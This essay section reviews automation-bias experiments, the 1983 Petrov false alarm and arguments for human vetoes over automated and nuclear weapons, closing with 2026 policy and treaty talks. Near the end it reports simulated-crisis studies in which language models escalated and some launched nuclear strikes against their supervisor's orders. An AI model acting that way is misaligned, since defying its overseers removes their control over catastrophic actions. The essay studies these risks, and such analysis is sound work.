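The two organisations had different defaults when a doubt was unresolved. The Soviet nuclear command did not launch on an alarm that nobody could confirm. American directives in the Gulf told crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Vincennes told headquarters that it would fire unless the aircraft turned away. The pilots probably never knew that anyone was waiting for them to turn. After the inquiry, Crist ordered his command to correct the directive.

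## What do experiments show about overriding a machine under time pressure?

The records of nuclear alarms and shootings are too one-sided to show how often people correctly overrule a machine. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know the right answer in advance and count every decision.

### How researchers measure automation bias

In a typical experiment, participants do a task with advice from a computer. The researchers make the advice wrong some of the time and count four outcomes.

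| | Participant follows the advice | Participant goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Wrong rejection |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong acceptance | Correct override |

Petrov's report was a correct override. Often accepting a machine's wrong advice is the usual sign of automation bias, while often rejecting its correct advice is a sign of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discard a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Neither count means much alone, because a participant who ignores all advice, for example, never accepts wrong advice.

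Researchers test whether a machine's advice caused a mistake either by comparing people who have the aid with people who don't, or by asking each participant for an answer before and after the advice. Some also count *omission errors*, in which the aid gives no alert about a problem and the person misses it.

### Early studies with simulated flights

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work in the 1990s. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

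On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.

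These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. According to the report's correlations, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them, although one passage of the text contradicts this.

In a second study, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member made no difference, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Neither an order to check every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Teaching students about automation bias reduced wrong acceptances from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but nothing reduced omission errors.

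Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there, which is another reason for caution about what Petrov said about the radar silence in later interviews.

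In another early study, the engineer Mary Cummings tested a simple aid for retargeting Tomahawk cruise missiles and saw a potential for automation bias. More automation did not necessarily make the controllers perform better.

### Trusting the aid more

People often say that time pressure makes operators defer to machines, which can mean that operators have too little time to check, trust the machine more, or no longer expect it to fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and their instructors had taught them to trust the system, so we cannot tell from their case which of these caused them to defer. Experiments can vary these causes one at a time, though many do not.

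*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024), the largest experiment on national-security decisions, is mainly about trust. Its participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

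Participants switched to the AI's answer only about two percentage points more often when they believed it was well tested. Their own background in AI mattered more. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20% of cases, those in the middle in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident in it. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates alone don't show who used the advice best. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice accurately more often, with the rate rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

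Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age and background in AI.

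The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when they believed it was well tested, while the public switched about as often either way. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets are a selected group, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public's 52% was close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this last problem but may not remove it.

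### Having less time

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time alone, because the harder rounds could combine a shorter limit with pictures that hid more of the aircraft. Three smaller studies varied the time more directly.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked volunteers, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assign missiles to missions, and analysed results from 16 of them. Each had five minutes, but in one of the two scenarios new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. Under this pressure the odds of using the automatic planner doubled, while the quality of the plans did not change significantly. The increase did not necessarily mean more bias towards automation, because the planner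 always followed the basic rules and could save time. Some participants were too overwhelmed to use it and said afterwards that they should have.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in 7% of the aided cases it was wrong and the expert abandoned a correct judgement. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made experts rely more on the AI, and their errors in such cases were larger.

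The third study used a task with no professional stakes. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. One condition offered a 50-cent bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Participants became worse at taking right advice and at resisting wrong advice, but the drop was statistically significant only when the AI's answer came with a written explanation. These explanations were persuasive text from a chatbot, which could have defended either answer. Participants took only 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to. Part of the harm from a deadline may therefore come from being aware of the time limit.

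Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and others in which they relied on it less. The difference may depend on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first judgement for the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In another, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, if they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their minds. People in a hurry may stick with whichever answer they have first. If so, a short deadline makes people who have already formed a view less likely to defer to the machine, and those who see its answer first more likely to.

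There is good evidence that people under time pressure rely more on automation in some tasks, but weaker evidence that they accept its wrong answers more often. None of these experiments shows how short a deadline must be before human judgement stops being useful.

### Errors that people stop expecting

Trust can come from a description of the machine, as it did in the aircraft experiments. It can also build up through a long run of correct answers, and people may then stop looking for errors without deciding to. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied. Failures frequent enough to annoy users also remind them to check the machine.

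Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise an AI agent that wrote code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect that no automatic check caught. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident.

Participants seemed more likely to catch a hidden defect straight after a visible failure. They found and fixed it in 12 of 24 such cases, compared with 1 of 11 when it came after a correct task. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. It fits what people told them in earlier interviews. One user had stopped checking after deciding that the AI was "doing a good job", and another said that catching the AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

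Someone with plenty of time can still overlook an error they don't expect, and extra time won't help if they have no reason to use it.

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, has received less attention, and the best-known recent figures for it are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

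But the number of trials suggests that the analysis included nearly every easier round with an AI adviser. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 such rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 516. If it did cover nearly all of them, many cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The true rate of wrong rejection would then be much lower than 44%, and the claim that cadets shared the public's aversion to algorithms would have little support. The finding about wrong acceptances is safer, because changing a right answer to a wrong one is a mistake however the trials are counted.

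Haduong and Smith's results show wrong rejection more clearly, since under time pressure their participants accepted less of the right advice and rejected less of the wrong advice. Time pressure can cause both errors by making people worse at telling good advice from bad, so it doesn't always make them more obedient.

Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates the case. The crew failed to look at good data rather than distrusting it, and nobody on board considered a clear verdict of "airliner" and dismissed it.

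Experience seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice. In Rosbach's study, pathologists with more years of practice, and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence doesn't show that someone is thinking independently. The AI improved performance on average, so an expert who ignored it could lose accuracy, and the experiment doesn't establish whether the most experienced pathologists rejected only the bad advice.

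### What this suggests about Serpukhov-15

Petrov was in a better position than most of these participants because he had minutes rather than seconds to decide. He also knew the task and the software, and both kinds of experience seem to reduce wrong acceptances. Because he distrusted Oko, he was ready to look for a computer error.

In other respects, the experiments gave reason to expect that Petrov would defer to the computer. It reported an attack, at its highest level of reliability, before he had formed his own judgment. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had an instrument they knew to be always right, and Petrov had no such instrument. A second officer watching the same screen might not have helped much, if the result for pairs of students applies. Officers with radar data would have been a much better check, since they had different evidence.

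If Oko had been in service for ten years without a false alarm, the same officer with the same training would probably have been less likely to object. He might still have objected, because five missiles would have been an odd number for a first strike. But he would have treated that number as a reason for doubt only if he was already looking for one, and ten years of good performance would have given him little cause to look.

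A more reliable system can therefore be less safe than its false-alarm rate suggests. If a system gives ten false alarms a year and a wary officer wrongly endorses one in 20, he will endorse one every two years on average. If engineers cut the false alarms to one a year, but the officer comes to endorse half of them because he rarely sees one, he will still endorse one every two years on average. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how fast wariness fades in a real warning centre. The improvement would still mean far fewer disturbances, but it would also make the human check look better than it was, because the officer would have fewer chances to be seen making a mistake.

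Deferring to a reliable machine is often reasonable, but a warning centre is different because real attacks are so rare. Take again the invented chance of one attack in 10,000 nights, and a system that never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The system is right on 99.9% of nights. Over 10,000 nights, it gives about ten false alarms and one real one, so about ten in eleven of its alarms are false, before anyone considers how many missiles it shows. An officer who remembers only that the system is almost never wrong will trust its alarms far too much.

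### How far the results apply

Most participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. The pilots and pathologists were working in their own professions, but the pathology study had only 28 people, and none of the experiments involved serving missile-warning officers. The closest to such officers were the cadets, who were students in an introductory course.

The stakes were also tiny. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark, and the online workers risked less than a dollar on each answer. People may check more carefully when lives are at risk, but that does not guarantee better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes in an AI-assisted diagnosis task took longer and, if anything, tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Longer decisions were associated with a better chance of keeping a correct judgement against wrong advice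 in the low-stakes group, but not in the high-stakes group. Even the higher stakes were trivial compared with those of a nuclear alarm, and there is no good way to test decisions at that level.

The experiments differ most from real warning systems in how often the machines failed. The AI was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and hotel-review experiments, and Skitka's aid failed a dozen times in about a hundred events. Participants usually knew the aid could fail, and several had seen it fail during practice. A warning system that failed this often would not stay in service. If people watch an aid more closely when they have recently seen it fail, these experiments probably underestimate how readily an operator would accept a rare error from a system that has worked for years. This is hard to test, because showing each participant a single error in 10,000 alerts, at ten seconds an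 alert, would take almost 28 hours per person.

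## Does the episode justify keeping a human veto in automated weapons?

Petrov appears in many arguments about AI and weapons, and the people who cite him do not all draw the same conclusion.

### How writers use the case

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use the case to warn about automation bias. They write that "Petrov did not fall victim to automation bias", but they class the incident as a near-accident. A siren and a red screen reading "launch" encouraged him to believe the computer. They suggest that a display showing only the flash the sensor had measured would have reduced this risk, although the officer would then have had to work out what the flash meant.

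They also cite the case to explain why a program that estimates the likelihood of a nuclear attack would be hard to build. People "can rely on a multitude of contextual factors", whereas a program of the kind they discuss has only the indicators that somebody chose in advance. But they don't claim that giving a person the final say is enough. The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had that authority but trusted the wrong signals.

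Writers who warn against automated retaliation often give a starker account, in which Soviet protocol called for a nuclear counterstrike, a report from Petrov would probably have set it off, and he prevented it by ignoring the alarm. They infer that an AI in control that night could have started a nuclear war.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite Petrov as evidence that "sufficient human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war". They say he broke procedure, and they ask whether military AI systems can "permit this type of human disobedience". They doubt that anyone should build weapons that are too dangerous to allow it.

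The best evidence conflicts with stories that Petrov ignored the alarm and broke procedure. He telephoned his superiors, and his unit's commander insisted that he had followed instructions. A military could therefore get the same result without leaving room for officers to break the rules, which few armed forces would accept. It only needs officers whose job includes saying when they think the machine is wrong, and superiors who will listen.

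The claim about an AI in control is also ambiguous. A program that took only Petrov's place would have confirmed the alarm to the same superiors, who had radars and, on the best available account, would have waited for explosions. A program that replaced the whole chain of command and fired on satellite data alone would have started a war. American false alarms are evidence against such a program regardless of what Petrov did. In the 18 months from January 1979, four of them each led officers to call a threat assessment conference, and a system that fired automatically on warnings that serious would have started a war within that time.

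### What a person can add

The best argument for a human veto is that a person can notice mistakes that the machine cannot. All of Oko's checks started from the sensor's signal, but Petrov could ask whether the signal itself was misleading.

A person can also use knowledge that nobody gave the machine. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a learning program could at best flag something as unusual. The people who write rules for a simpler program may not know which signs to look for either. A country preparing to strike first might look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate.

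People and programs also tend to make different mistakes. Researchers can alter an input so that a neural network, the type of program behind most recent AI, misidentifies it with high confidence. An enemy could do the same, and the alteration might not fool a person.

How much a human veto helps depends on whether the person and the program make the same mistakes. Suppose a program wrongly proposes to fire 100 times, and the person checking it would normally approve one wrong proposal in ten. If their errors are unrelated, ten wrong shots remain. If whatever caused the program's error also misleads the person half the time, 55 remain, made up of those 50 and a tenth of the other 50. Sunlight on a cloud could cause an error in Oko's program without affecting what Petrov knew about American strategy, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on except the computer's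 classification.

### How good does the person have to be?

A veto does harm as well as good, because the person holding it will sometimes stop a right shot. The earlier formula for when to act also extends to this case. Suppose a machine proposes *F* wrong shots and *T* right ones over some period. A person with a veto stops a share *s* of the wrong shots and a share *v* of the right ones, counting any right shot approved too late as stopped. As before, *A* is the harm of acting wrongly and *W* is the harm of waiting wrongly.

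The veto prevents harm of *F* × *s* × *A* and causes harm of *T* × *v* × *W*. It is worth having when the first is larger, which means when

*s* / *v* > (*T* × *W*) / (*F* × *A*)

The left-hand side measures how well the person tells wrong shots from right ones. Someone who stops both kinds equally often scores 1.

The table uses the invented costs from the earlier examples. It also assumes that there are ten false nuclear alarms for every real one and that ships' systems are right half the time.

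| | Right proposals for each wrong one | *W* / *A* | Score the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear force that can absorb a strike | 0.1 | 1/99 | 0.001 |
| Warship and possible airliner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gun, with a friendly helicopter nearby | 1 | About 4 | About 4 |
| Gun over empty sea | 1 | 999 | 999 |

The 1983 alarm is an easy test for a human veto to pass, because in the nuclear case even an officer who vetoed launches at random would improve matters. An officer who vetoed every launch would do better still, so the country would be better off with a rule against launching on such a warning.

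On the warship, any ability to tell airliners from attackers makes the veto worthwhile. With a friendly helicopter nearby, a sailor who stops 80% of the wrong shots helps if he stops or delays fewer than 20% of the right ones. Over empty sea, a sailor who stopped every wrong shot would do more harm than good if he let through more than one real drone in 999.

The formula counts only the harm from mistakes, and some people have other reasons for wanting a human to decide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes two analysts who see uses for AI in nuclear deterrence but want "accountable humans" to make the moral judgement to use the weapons. That is a serious reason for human control, but it doesn't depend on Petrov having been right.

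### Objections to the argument from Petrov

Petrov could not stop a launch, so his case cannot show that vetoes work. A report has the same effect as a veto if superiors believe it, but the result then depends on them as much as on the officer. The Soviet arrangement also protected against an officer who froze, because no launch could go ahead without the leaders' agreement. Copying what worked in 1983 would therefore mean requiring human consent for weapons to be used, which is a stronger rule than a veto.

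The Soviet officers who came closest to holding a final veto worked for Perimeter, the backup system for ordering retaliation. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. According to Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials, leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion, it would have checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would have passed to the duty officers in an underground bunker. These officers could have refused, but Petrov's case is poor evidence of whether they would have, because they would have had no superiors to consult and good reason to think their country had been hit.

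**Could a program have done the same?** A rule about the number of missiles could have caught the false alarm, so supporters of vetoes point instead to errors that nobody anticipated. Horowitz and colleagues made this argument in 2019 mainly about older programs that follow fixed rules. A current language model could apply the five-missile argument without anyone writing it as a rule, so a person's general knowledge is a weaker reason for a veto than it was then.

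People's wider knowledge can also be wrong. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program that compared American and Soviet strength and was meant to tell leaders when they needed to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to send it information that matched what the leaders already believed, and its results reinforced those beliefs. Petrov thought an American attack unlikely, but another officer could have taken the same political news as a reason to believe the alarm.

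It is hard to know how a modern AI system would behave in a nuclear crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. In one experiment, all five models tended to escalate. In a later one with 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. These models are now old, and a simulated crisis differs from the work of a warning centre. But a military could not easily check that a newer model was safer, because Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make such decisions. Requiring human consent limits the damage if the model behaves unexpectedly.

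**People also shoot down airliners.** In the shootings from 1983 to 2024, people had to fire the weapon, and the computer system on USS Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code. A human veto over the computer would not have helped the Vincennes crew. Letting the computer block the crew's shot might have, for example if it had been set to protect aircraft that were climbing and sending a civil code. But an enemy could imitate an airliner to exploit such a block, and it would not have saved Korean Air Lines 007, which the radars correctly showed as unidentified. Still, if people and machines make different mistakes, a navy that lets its crews overrule the computer has some reason to let the computer block a crew's shot as well.

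A slow veto can get the defenders killed. In the formula, every correct shot that comes too late counts against the person, and when the target is a fast missile, that could be most of the correct shots. Supporters of vetoes can reply that people may make their decisions earlier. A captain can decide in advance whether to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may fire in and where the ship's helicopter will fly. This is real control, and for some weapons probably the only useful kind. But it isn't a veto over a particular shot, and it would not have let anyone look at one alarm and reject it, as Petrov did.

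The hardest objection to answer is that launch posture and second sensors protect better than a person does. Soviet leaders could wait for radar tracks and explosions whatever Petrov said, and a country that doesn't need to fire quickly can survive many mistakes by its officers. A person still adds something, because two working sensors can agree about a real rocket that is not part of an attack.

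Posture also affects how much of the decision governments hand to machines. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states confident they can retaliate have little reason to accept the risks of automation, while states that fear losing their weapons in a first strike may accept them. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. If this is right, a government could do more for human control by making its rivals' forces less vulnerable than by citing the Petrov case to them.

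### Does removing the person make threats more credible?

A government might want to remove the veto to make its nuclear threats more credible. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver knows that he cannot swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to automated launch systems. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is usually irrational, so the other side may doubt that a human leader would do it, but a computer can be programmed to do it anyway.

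Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that he had explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In some versions Putin would make the final decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

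In the first experiment, 800 members of the public read about either an automated threat or an ordinary one. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of accidental nuclear use 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11% of the others.

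The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third involved 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39% for either threat, but were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

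The experiments therefore give moderate evidence that automation would make a nuclear threat more effective, and weaker evidence that politicians would find such a threat more credible. The experiments also made the threat unusually clear, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, as Horowitz and colleagues note, a government would struggle to prove what its software would do. It could therefore give up control without convincing its opponent that it had done so.

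Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending automated launch systems, and the 1983 alarm illustrates the danger. The machine in their scenario launches in response to warning sensors, so a reflection off a cloud could set it off. The threat frightens people partly because nobody in Petrov's position could stop the launch. This helps the government making the threat, so leaders are most tempted to break promises of human control where those promises are most needed.

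### What an operator would need

Petrov's success depended on several things besides his judgement. Imagining the episode without each one in turn shows what a weapon's operator would need to succeed as he did.

Petrov knew what an attack should look like, and his superiors had radar, so they could judge the alarm on independent evidence. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

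The operator needs enough time to check the evidence and give an order that can still take effect. If checking a target takes 20 seconds and the target arrives in 15, the operator has to approve or refuse the attack without finishing the check.

If Petrov had said nothing, no missiles would have been launched, and if he had dismissed a real attack, his country would not have been defenceless. Both facts matter because a weapon can require permission to fire and still put its operator in a position where waiting is fatal.

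*Knowledge of how the system fails.* Petrov worked on Oko's software and knew it was unreliable. Operators of a reliable system rarely see it fail, so a military has to show them failures on purpose. The US Army did this after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and crews now train on similar scenarios. This training would be harder with an AI system that its own developers cannot fully explain, because nobody could give the operators a list of its typical mistakes.

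Operators with a veto need protection from blame. Petrov received no reward and was reprimanded over his logbook. Soviet officers had lost their posts for failing to shoot down American aircraft, which pushed the commanders on Sakhalin towards firing at a South Korean airliner. An operator who expects punishment for a wrong veto, but can blame the computer for a wrong shot, has good reason to let the machine fire. Armed forces could reduce this pressure by judging decisions on the evidence available at the time, and by investigating wrong approvals as thoroughly as wrong vetoes.

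Any military willing to pay for it can train its crews and treat them fairly. Whether it can give them the other things they need depends mostly on the weapon and its task.

| Weapon or decision | Independent evidence | Time | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation by a country with secure forces | Radars, then explosions | Half an hour or more | Nothing is launched, and retaliation remains possible |
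| Planned strike on a building | Images and reports from other sources | Hours or days | The building survives for now |
| Warship facing an unidentified aircraft | Radio, transponder, other ships | Minutes | The crew may die if it is hostile |
| Ship's gun against missiles or drones | Little besides its own sensors | Seconds | The ship may be hit if the gun needs permission |
| Drone that has lost its radio link | None that the operator can use | None | Whatever its designers programmed |

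Nuclear launch decisions and planned strikes can meet all the conditions, so requiring human consent there has little downside and guards against unforeseen errors. The warship partly meets them. Its crew needs a quick way to check a target, such as a clear display of altitude or a line to another ship, more than it needs extra authority. The gun's operator doesn't have enough time, so people have to make their decisions beforehand.

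A drone without a radio link is a different problem because no order can reach it. Designers can make it abort the attack when it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop it by jamming the signal. Horowitz and colleagues worry about the most dangerous form of this weapon, an uncrewed aircraft or torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead and might get out of control.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including weapons that an operator can override. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons.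 The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. This exemption fits the conclusion that a veto over each shot makes the least sense in such defenses.

The directive's terms are still in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In July 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of such weapons and setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare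 Command* that the memo came two months after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed the command.

The promises about nuclear weapons are firmer. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz write that China, France and Britain have also made commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. They do not list Russia, which built Perimeter. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

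Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a November 2026 conference in Geneva. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts have two years to write the text, and nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

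Some accounts call the conference's outcome progress and others call it a failure. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a delay until 2028. The conference asked the experts to produce a text, which is more than another round of discussion. But it works by consensus, so any government can still block the result.

In the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included Bessent's point about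 military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

"Involved" is a weak requirement, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was involved in the decision, and so was everyone in the control room of USS Vincennes. An agreement could instead require that a weapon do nothing until a person consents, that the person have evidence from a second source, and that there be enough time to use that evidence. Governments could fairly easily write the first requirement into a treaty on nuclear weapons. None of the three would be practical for a ship's gun, and a treaty that included them would probably lose the support of every navy that faces drones.

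Checking compliance would be hard whatever the wording. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with Cold War nuclear treaties, under which inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile's warheads gave off to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a weapon's software waits for a person's decision. They could watch a demonstration, but the owner could change the software the next day.
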